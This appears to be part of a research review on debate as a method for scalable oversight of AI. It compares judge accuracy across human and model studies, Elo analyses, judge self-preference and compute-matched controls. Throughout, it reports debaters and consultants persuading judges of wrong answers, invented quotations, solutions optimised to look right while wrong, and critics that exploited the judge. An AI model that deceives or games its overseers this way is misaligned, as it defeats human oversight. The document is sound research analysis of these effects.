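The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. A group with many wrong answers tends to improve even if people change their minds at random, because more of the changes are corrections. If the 23 judges who switched had done so at random, the expected gain would have been about four points. The actual gain was 16 points, so the low start explains only part of it. The low start matters more when comparing final scores. Debate finished nine points ahead of consultancy, a difference that could easily arise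 by chance with groups of this size.

In two other experiments, 127 and 105 people judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. The debate raised their accuracy by 11.0 and 3.8 points respectively, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, a total of 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16, and the larger sample makes the gain less likely to be due to chance.

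Debate raised the accuracy of erroneous judges from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing, and that of grounded judges from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance, so there is little evidence that the benefit carried over.

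Combining judges may help more. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when the researchers took majority votes from groups of three people who had seen the same debate. Discussion after the debate barely improved accuracy.

### Model judges in the 2026 study

The same debates gave mixed results with language models as judges. The table shows models that the researchers hadn't told what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After debate | p (corrected) |
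|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

The high starting scores suggest that the models had met many of these facts in training. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points, so its small improvement doesn't show that debate is a poor source of information. But prior knowledge can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other and moved in opposite directions. Claude's fall after debate narrowly misses statistical significance. Claude also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may handle persuasive arguments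 poorly in general.

The order of the arguments strongly affected the three small open models at the bottom of the table. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. These judges lost much of their accuracy because they favoured whichever argument they read first, which reflects their skill as judges more than the debates themselves.

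To create mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues also told models which general claim to believe. Half of the judges got the true claim and half the false one, which brought starting accuracy close to 50%. Two of the five larger models then improved significantly: Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. The paper's title, which states that weaker models don't correct their judgments, is therefore too sweeping. With Claude, debate made the correctly instructed judges slightly more accurate and the misled ones slightly less. But being told to believe a claim isn't the same as believing it. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, so the results may partly show how each model handled conflicting instructions.

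Three other limits affect the comparison between people and models:

- **The capability gap is uncertain.** Carro and colleagues relied on public leaderboards to show that the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was more capable than the model judges. They didn't report its accuracy on these questions, so it may have known little more than the best judges. They acknowledge that the gap is narrow for the larger models.
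- **The study ran many tests.** It included more than 40 experiments with models. The researchers corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but for the models they did so separately for each research question. GPT-5.2's 0.044 would probably not survive a correction across the whole study.
- **No experts checked the statements.** The researchers took the true ones from specialist sources and wrote the false ones themselves.

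### Is there a useful range of judge ability?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. This fits the 2024 results on closed tasks, where every judge except those in the middle did worse with debate. It also fits the drop in accuracy for small models in their own study, and perhaps the result for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too similar to the debater.

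Their human judges fit this pattern less well. Carro and colleagues presume that people had the largest gap, yet people benefited. A possible explanation is that knowing the facts and assessing arguments are separate abilities, though they usually go together in language models. A person may know very little about mirror-image molecules but still be good at comparing two arguments, while a small model may know more of the facts but follow whichever argument comes first. If so, debate helps judges who lack knowledge but can assess arguments, and a single scale of "capability" would not measure the two separately. Elasky and colleagues similarly proposed that the critic must be better than the judge and that the judge must check the critic's claims.

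More rounds might also extend the range to weaker judges. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped more when they had weakened the judge, and nearly restored the accuracy lost.

The proposed range is still a guess, because Carro and colleagues compared existing judges that differ in many ways. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, a judge with no ability chooses between the two answers at random, and accuracy never falls as ability rises. That model doesn't describe how a judge could do worse with a debate than alone, as Gemma did. A better test would keep the debates the same and vary the judge's knowledge separately from its skill at comparing arguments.

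### Judges with opposing beliefs

The topics in the 2026 study were obscure, so most judges had no strong views about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. Copies of GPT-4o acted as debaters or consultants and had access to reference sources. Judges gave an answer before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

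| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better, while debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. Without the judges' first answers, it would have been easy to conclude that debate works best on people with mainstream beliefs.

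The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so general beliefs about COVID-19 were a poor predictor of who would judge a particular claim correctly. The study is therefore a better test of how people treat their first answers than of whether debate can overcome a false worldview.

Those first answers had a clear effect on how judges used a consultant:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
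|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The table shows that judges mostly gave way when a consultant disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance. About half of the judges who were right abandoned their answer when a consultant argued against it. Three quarters of those who were wrong switched when the consultant was right, so judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 73% of sessions.

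Judges who started with the correct answer were more likely to be misled by consultancy if they were unsure of it. Among those with confidence of 40% or lower, 40.7% gave up the right answer after consultancy, compared with 11.8% after debate. Among those with confidence above 70%, 26.7% gave it up after consultancy and 13.1% after debate. Having an opposing debater seems to protect judges most when they are unsure.

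Rahman and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge. It scored 69.8% with debate, and 78.5% when it was given a persona based on a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew that persona. They suggest that such judges could supervise advanced models. But the judges and debaters were the same model, so the result doesn't show what a weaker judge could do.

### When the judge has already seen the model's answer

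In practice, an overseer will often know the model's answer before starting to check it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

In their first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant overall effect on how much people improved. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Accepting every answer the model gave would have scored 75%, higher than either group.

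In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. For each of 48 questions, they gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. One group also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. This group was right 73% of the time and the other 74%, so the list didn't help. On average, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer during their research, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

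Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. But the questions were hard, and an unbiased researcher might have found the same misleading evidence. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the other participants. A larger group like this, scored separately on the questions the model got wrong, would show whether seeing the model's answer first causes the mistakes.

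## Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

The long-run case for debate depends on how the judge's accuracy changes when the debaters improve and the judge doesn't, because models will probably become much more capable while the people overseeing them won't. Debate's proponents hope that the judge will become more accurate. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, each improvement in the debaters should help the honest side more than the dishonest one.

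Some experiments find that judges are more accurate when debaters are stronger. But researchers often get stronger debaters by switching to a different model, and models also differ in what they know, how carefully they quote, how readily they defend falsehoods and how much they resemble the judge. Accuracy may rise only because better models write more useful text under any protocol.

### How Elo ratings measure debating skill

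Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use. Different debaters argue against each other (cross-play), and a debater wins when the judge picks its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair also argues with the sides swapped, and the researchers average the two results. They then find the ratings that best reproduce the win rates under this formula, where E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings:

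chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Debaters with equal ratings each win half the time. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins 76%.

Researchers can calculate the ratings without knowing the correct answers, because the ratings depend only on which debater convinces the judge. They then measure accuracy through self-play, in which two copies of the same debater argue for opposite answers, and check how often the judge picks the correct one. They plot each debater on a graph, with its rating on the horizontal axis and the judge's accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points rise from left to right, judges are more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

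The formula does not require the points to rise. Each debater can be treated as two players with separate ratings, one who always has the correct answer and one who always has the wrong answer. These two players meet in self-play, so the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between their ratings. If a debater is rated 50 with the correct answer and −50 with the wrong one, the judge will be right 64% of the time. A new version that is 200 points better in both roles will beat the old version about three times out of four, but the judge will still be right only 64% of the time when the new version debates itself. Accuracy rises only if debaters improve more at defending the correct answer than at defending the wrong one.

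### The trend on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues held a tournament of 20 debaters on the QuALITY stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They built the debaters from four language models. Some debaters picked the best of several drafts (best-of-N), some rewrote their arguments after criticism from another model, and some did both.

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. In self-play on a separate set of questions, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' rating. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 judge the same debates. Accuracy was still higher with stronger debaters, and stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debating skill.

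In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This difference is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because part of it is arithmetic. Consultants are assigned answers at random, so agreeing with them more often lowers the highest accuracy a judge can reach. Self-play debates have no such ceiling, because only one of the two copies can win, however persuasive both become.

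### What else differs between the debaters

A debater's base model predicted its rating better than anything else in the tournament. Debaters based on GPT-4-Turbo did best, and several of their advantages have little to do with answering an opponent.

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's quotations mostly passed the automatic check against the story, while weaker debaters more often invented quotations or repeated themselves. They think this is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's higher rating. A judge who can't see the story and trusts only verified quotations will learn more from a debater that quotes accurately, whether or not an opponent replies.

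Honesty training could have a similar effect. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also warn that this training may handicap the dishonest side, and suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful. If stronger models have had more honesty training, judges may be more accurate with them because the models are worse at lying.

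A debater's own beliefs may matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives models separate Elo ratings for arguing with and against their initial opinion, and its title states the result. This effect could make judges more accurate with stronger models even if the models were no better at debating. Suppose a debater arguing for what it believes has the equivalent of a 100-point Elo advantage over its copy on the other side. The judge will then be right 64% of the time when the model believes the correct answer and 36% of the time when it believes the wrong one. The judge's overall accuracy will be about 53% with a model that knows 60% of the answers and about 61% with one that knows 90%, although the two models differ only in how much they know.

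Best-of-N avoids most of these problems because it compares a model with itself. But in the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and served as the main judge. A debater that picks the best of 16 drafts this way is using the argument its judge already scored highest, so some of its higher rating may reflect preferences specific to that judge. This can't be the whole explanation, since stronger debaters also improved accuracy when a different model judged the debates.

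### A weaker trend on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 on a wider range of tasks. Their debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that picked the best of four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge.

The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge. On tasks where the judge saw everything, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when only the debaters can see the text. They consider the overall effect of debater strength on accuracy relatively small, and doubt that the strong trend on QuALITY generalizes well to other tasks.

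Two details of this experiment make it hard to credit the trend to the exchange between debaters. The debates consisted only of opening arguments, so the debaters could not reply to each other. And in the only comparison within a single model, using the best of four drafts instead of a single draft raised the rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

A later replication used grade-school mathematics problems, with nothing hidden from the judges. The experimenters generated a wrong answer and a faulty solution for each of 100 problems. Seven models then debated in a single round before four judges, and ratings were calculated in the same way. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy, and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

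### Judges that favour similar models

The ratings in the mathematics experiment depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 most often favored the GPT-3.5 debater, and Llama2-7B most often favored the larger Llama2-13B. Both GPT judges, but neither Llama judge, ranked Llama2-7B last among the seven debaters. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its abilities. They speculate that judges prefer text from their own model family.

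*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this preference more broadly, with nine judges scoring 39 models' answers to difficult questions in 14 subjects. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, and the correlations were statistically significant.

A judge's preference for debaters that resemble it cancels out in self-play, because both copies resemble the judge equally. In cross-play, it raises the rating of any debater that resembles the judge. This matters most when the judge is also one of the best debaters, as GPT-4-Turbo was in the main QuALITY tournament. The preference could raise its rating while its better quotations raise the judge's accuracy, which would make the link between rating and accuracy look stronger than it is. Khan and colleagues looked for this effect and found that changing the judge altered the ranking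 of some debaters, but they saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters based on the same model.

### The same rise without debate

If better models simply write more useful arguments, accuracy should also rise with speaker strength in protocols without an exchange. A preliminary study tested this at an earlier stage of the project in which Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy.

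The researchers created 16 debaters of varying skill from two open models, Llama2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B. They varied the training data, gave one version extra training on winning debates, and tried four settings of best-of-N sampling, which selects the best of N drafts. As expected, the larger model, more training data and more drafts all raised win rates. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained for better calibration, and it judged single-round debates about stories it could not see.

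Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, although the relationship was noisy. The relationship was nearly identical in double consultancy, where the judge reads two cases from speakers who had no training against an opponent. Overall accuracy was also about the same in the two protocols (p = 0.38). A researcher who had run only the debates could have mistaken the upward trend for evidence in favor of debate.

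The result doesn't count heavily against debate, because in a single round the two protocols differ only in how the speakers learned to argue. The researchers weren't surprised, and expected any benefit of debate to appear in longer exchanges or with more capable models.

The study also found that judges' accuracy in ordinary consultancy stayed level or rose slightly as the consultants improved, whereas Khan and colleagues had found a steep fall. The researchers suspect the results differ because they had trained their judge not to defer to the speaker. The steep fall may therefore be due as much to an overly trusting judge as to the consultancy protocol.

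Before that training, the judge was also vulnerable to repetition. When the researchers added a sentence restating the wrong answer to the beginning and end of the dishonest debater's speeches, the judge's error rate rose by ten percentage points. Self-play could miss this kind of weakness, because if both copies learn to repeat their answers, both benefit and the effects may cancel out.

### One model at different stages of training

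Comparing versions of a single model removes most of the differences between model families. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) compared versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's, and training rewarded speeches that convinced the judge.

Debaters' ratings rose with training and with best-of-N, and the two gains were additive. But the ratings had no strong effect on judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan suggests the models were not yet capable enough. The test may also have been too small to show a modest trend, since an accuracy of about 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

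Training the judge made a clearer difference. Its accuracy, averaged over debaters of all strengths, rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as it learned from questions with known answers. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without the debaters' arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge hadn't just become better at guessing answers without the arguments.

Radhakrishnan also looked at debates between unequal opponents and found that the judge's accuracy depended heavily on how much stronger or weaker the honest debater was than the dishonest one. This doesn't affect self-play, where both debaters are copies of the same model, but results from evenly matched debates can't show how accurate a judge would be when the dishonest debater is better at arguing.

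Arnesen and colleagues got a more favourable result when they compared versions of their Llama-3-8B speakers saved at different points in training. From the first version to the last, the debater's estimated win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the accuracy of a fixed judge rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate with them. Judge accuracy showed no upward trend in double consultancy either, although it had in the preliminary study.

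The debaters had learned more than how to exploit their own judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests much of what they learned worked only on the judge they trained against.

This is the best evidence that judges become more accurate when debaters get better at debating, and not just when the experimenter picks a better model. It still leaves several things open:

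- **The improvement may depend on the hidden text.** The debaters learned to quote more, which helps a judge who can't see the story. If the judge could already see everything, the same training might not help.
- **The exchange may play no part.** Judges did just as well with the one-turn debaters, so the trend supports training speakers against an opponent more than it supports letting them answer each other.
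- **The judge wasn't weaker than the debaters.** It was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than Llama-3-8B in everything except access to the story.
- **The range of skill is narrow.** All the debaters were versions of one small model, and a four-point rise over that range may not continue with much stronger ones. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger debaters might find strategies that confuse the judge.

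### Varying debaters and judges independently

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many combinations of debaters and judges, using each of 13 language models, from Llama-3.2-3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, in both roles. Two models debated for three rounds, and the judge won if it chose the correct answer. The researchers rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared both ratings with its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

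On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but a debater's general ability made no difference to how often judges got the answer wrong. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on a logic task. On BoolQ, general ability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

Engels and colleagues find this promising, because it suggests that a good judge can remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But it is weaker than the result debate's proponents hope for, because if the debaters' general ability has no effect, a fixed judge doesn't become more accurate as they improve. The lack of an effect also conflicts with the upward trend that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY, though with only 20 questions from each dataset, Engels and colleagues could easily have missed a modest trend.

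The study also can't show how much the debates helped, because it didn't test the judges alone or with a consultant. Better judges may have scored higher on TruthfulQA because they already knew more of the answers.

An experimenter needs to vary both the strength of the speakers and the protocol to attribute a trend in judge accuracy to debate. The invented figures below show a judge's accuracy with double consultancy and two possible results for debate.

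| | Weak speakers | Strong speakers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double consultancy | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| Debate, first possibility | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Debate, second possibility | 68% | 80% | +12 |

In the first possibility, stronger speakers add eight points under either protocol, and debate adds two points regardless of speaker strength, so debate's advantage doesn't grow as models improve. In the second, stronger speakers add four more points with debate than with double consultancy. Statisticians call this extra gain an interaction, and the long-run case for debate depends on it. An experimenter who ran only debates would see accuracy rise in both cases and couldn't tell how much of the rise depended on the protocol.

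By this test, the preliminary study with 16 debaters resembles the first possibility, except that debate had no clear advantage. The results from Arnesen and colleagues' trained models fit the second better, because judge accuracy rose only with debate.

The grid also needs more than one judge, because debate's advantage can depend on the judge. The mathematics replication is close to a full grid, with seven speakers, four judges, and both debate and consultancy, but it has only 100 questions and no double consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also varied all three factors in an additional test on claims about COVID-19 and climate. Their weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, was swayed as much by weak consultants as by strong ones. With such a judge, stronger speakers may have little effect.

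The larger 2026 studies mostly varied the judge and kept the speakers the same. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with disagreement resolution, their protocol in which the speakers can change their minds. Disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better with the weakest judge, but debate did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with two stronger judges. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing a stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, and with the simpler prompt the lead was no longer statistically significant.

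Khan and colleagues had found the opposite: debate's advantage over consultancy grew as the judge improved. The difference may come from what the judge can see. On a programming task, a stronger judge can check the solution without a critic, so consultancy catches up with debate. When the story is hidden, even a stronger judge can't look for the passage that a dishonest consultant left out, but it can make better use of an opposing debater who quotes it.

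## Are the gains only more tokens, rounds or samples?

An experimenter can give a judge better arguments by using a stronger model, or by letting the same model write more, think for longer, or produce several drafts and keep the best one. Debate usually gets more of all three than its baseline, if only because it has two speakers. When judges do better with debate, the extra computation may be the reason, and a simpler procedure with the same computation might have worked just as well.

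### Four budgets

Researchers usually measure computation in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A single total hides a lot, though, because a protocol can change four separate budgets:

- the text the speakers write, including drafts that the judge never sees
- the speakers' hidden reasoning before each speech
- the text the judge reads
- the judge's own work, such as reasoning step by step or voting several times

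Extra tokens, rounds and samples could each raise accuracy in a different way. A speaker with several drafts can discard the weak ones, and one with more time to think may find a bug it would otherwise miss. A longer transcript may contain the fact that settles the question, and repeated votes average out a judge's random errors. More text doesn't always help, though. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics in 2026, they had to cap output length to stop the critics from exploiting the judge.

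The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues shows how far the budgets can differ. It limited speeches to 150 words and used best-of-4 selection for debaters. Speakers also reasoned privately before writing each draft. The table covers three rounds and assumes that every speaker used the full word limit.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the speakers write | 3 | 24 |
| Words in those drafts | 450 | 3,600 |
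| Passages of hidden reasoning | 3 | 24 |
| Speakers' words that the judge reads | 450 | 900 |
| What the judge writes | Two questions and a verdict | A verdict |

A debate judge reads twice as much text from the speakers as a consultancy judge does, but the debaters draft eight times as much as the consultant. Giving the consultant 300 words per speech would equalize the reading and still leave a fourfold difference in drafting.

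Khan and colleagues came closer to matching debate and consultancy. They doubled the consultants' word limit and had speakers in both protocols pick the best of 16 drafts, which allows up to 14,400 drafted words over three rounds in either protocol. Two debaters still produce twice as many drafts as one consultant, each half as long.

### Fewer rounds, fewer drafts

In Kenton and colleagues' study, cutting the rounds or the debaters' drafts to one had little effect on judge accuracy. The result for rounds held in both protocols, so transcript length is unlikely to explain debate's lead over consultancy. A one-round debate has at most 300 words from the speakers, fewer than the 450 in a three-round consultancy. But speakers answer each other in the later rounds, so if removing those rounds changes little, the exchange probably wasn't contributing much. Arnesen and colleagues' results with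 one-turn debates and Elasky and colleagues' results with debates without rebuttals also suggest that the exchange adds little.

The consultants apparently didn't get the same selection step as the debaters. The paper's instructions for choosing a draft are adapted from the debate judge's instructions, and it has no equivalent for consultants. This difference probably didn't create debate's advantage, because debaters did about as well without the selection step.

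Giving consultants the same selection among four drafts might have widened debate's lead, because it would also have helped them defend the wrong answers they were assigned. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Equal computation therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral when a protocol uses it to make falsehoods more convincing.

A larger budget for the judge didn't help either. Besides step-by-step reasoning, Kenton and colleagues tried running each debate twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, which doubled the compute. This slightly reduced the variance of the results but didn't significantly change average accuracy.

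These null results come from one set of models and don't rule out small effects. The models also had no training in debate, and Kenton and colleagues point out that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

### Selecting solutions by debate

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested the token explanation more directly by giving a single speaker as many tokens as a debate. Most debate experiments measure whether the judge's verdict is correct, but Arcadia measured what it calls proposer accuracy, which is whether the solution that convinces the judge is correct. This is closer to what matters in training, where the judge's score is the reward. A judge that makes many mistakes can still train a model to produce better solutions, as long as its scores are informative on average.

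Training a model for every variant would be expensive, so the researchers imitated training with nested best-of-N:

1. A proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. A critic, the same model, writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version of the protocol, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads one path through this tree, such as a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the probability it gives to either word.
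4. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers draw *m* critiques of a solution and keep the one with the lowest score. They average this over all possible draws to get the solution's score.
5. To imitate a trained proposer, they draw *n* solutions and keep the one with the highest score from step 4. Proposer accuracy is the probability that this solution is correct.

The selection is nested because the critic's choice in step 4 determines the scores that the proposer's choice in step 5 depends on. The researchers don't need new text for each value of *n* and *m*, because they can calculate the probabilities from the drafts they already have. If *N* solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), the probability of keeping the one with rank *r* is:

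P(r) = (r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. Increasing *n* therefore optimizes the proposer more strongly for the judge's approval.

An invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows how a critic can change which solution wins.

| | Judge's score, no critic | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Average | Lowest |
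|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution wins. With an ordinary critic (*m* = 1), each solution's score is the average over its critiques, and the correct solution wins. Choosing the most damaging critique widens the margin but doesn't change the winner.

The main experiments used 28 questions from three sets of tasks: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Even so, the full tree took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet per question and cost about $500.

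When the proposer faced only the judge, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI. On LiveCodeBench, it made the solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic countered this problem on LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but lowered it on the proofs.

### Giving the proposer a debate's worth of thinking

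The extra rounds also add tokens, so the researchers ran a control without a critic. In this control, Sonnet wrote new solutions with hidden reasoning switched on and a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined.

The extra thinking raised proposer accuracy on all three sets of tasks. It did better than debate only on miniF2F-Lean, and the researchers suggest this is because writing a formal proof depends more on a long chain of reasoning. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On two of the three sets, accuracy still fell as selection against the judge grew stronger, so thinking longer didn't remove the incentive to write wrong solutions that look right.

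This is good evidence that debate's advantage on the first two sets doesn't come only from the length of one transcript. But the control matches only the tokens of one debate, not the number of transcripts. A solution with no critic gets one score from the judge. With a critic, its score draws on 50 critiques, and with rebuttals it draws on 1,000 transcripts.

A follow-up comment on the post compares two ways of using extra critiques and rebuttals. One is to average the judge's scores over ordinary samples, and the other is to select the sample that most helps its own side. Averaging had a large effect. Adversarial selection added very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included both critiques and rebuttals. Much of debate's apparent benefit may therefore come from averaging many noisy assessments of the same solution.

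The judge might have reached equally stable scores by itself, given more computation. The researchers tested this on LiveCodeBench by letting the judge reason step by step and sampling its verdict eight times. The judge then chose better solutions without a critic, but its results with a critic hardly changed, and critiques still helped more than its own reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the critiques coming from a stronger model. However, the budgets weren't equal, because eight samples from the judge are far fewer than 50 critiques.

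### Does it help to pick the strongest critique?

Debate theory assumes an opponent who looks for the most damaging objection. In these experiments, choosing the strongest of ten critiques gave essentially the same proposer accuracy as using ordinary ones, and so did choosing the best rebuttals.

The researchers treat this as inconclusive. As *m* grows, the estimates rely on fewer critiques and become noisier. On some tasks, ordinary critiques had already brought accuracy close to its limit. A stronger critic might matter more on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to evade an ordinary one.

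The effect behind the average also varied between questions. Stronger selection of critiques helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mostly by finding a critique with a numerical counterexample. One of these questions asks for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample answer. A weak critique checked a small case, two points each joined to a central starting point, and wrongly concluded that the formula's answer of 6 was correct. The judge scored the solution 0.59. The strongest critique gave 4 as the true answer, and the score fell to zero.

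Neither critique calculated the answer correctly. The walk takes one step to reach either outer point and then four more, on average, to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The strong critique was right to reject the formula, but it convinced the judge with a wrong number. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards any number that differs from the proposer's, and a similar mistake could persuade the judge to reject a correct solution. On another question, even the strongest critique contained no valid counterexample, and selection made the results worse.

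Several features of the experiment could have weakened the critics. To save money, the researchers switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning. Critics often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw, which could make the judge distrust them. In the main experiments, the judge had to answer in a single word because the method needs a fine-grained score for each transcript. The researchers didn't test other instructions for the debaters, but they found similar trends with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time. Best-of-N can't show whether a model trained on many questions would learn a trick that fools the judge on all of them.

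### A second consultant instead of a critic

Another way to equalize computation is to give the baseline a second speaker. Elasky and colleagues did this in their May 2026 study on programming tasks with their two Qwen pairings. Two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's work, and the judge gave a verdict on each solution. The scores are macro-F1.

| Speakers and judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference | p |
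|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 | 0.003 |

The main text cites +0.021 and −0.056 as evidence that a second consultant "does not close the gap to debate". The appendix shows that these figures compare two consultants with one. The calculation doesn't include debate, so the figures don't measure the gap itself. Whether a gap remains depends on debate's score, which comes from elsewhere in the study.

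The claim holds for the larger pairing. Debate scored 0.833, about 12 points more than two consultants and 14 points more than one. The second consultant's effect had a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to +5.6 points, so even the top of that range would close less than half of debate's lead over one consultant. With the simpler judge's instructions, that lead was only 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues didn't report a second-consultant test with those instructions, but an effect within the same range wouldn't quite close that gap either.

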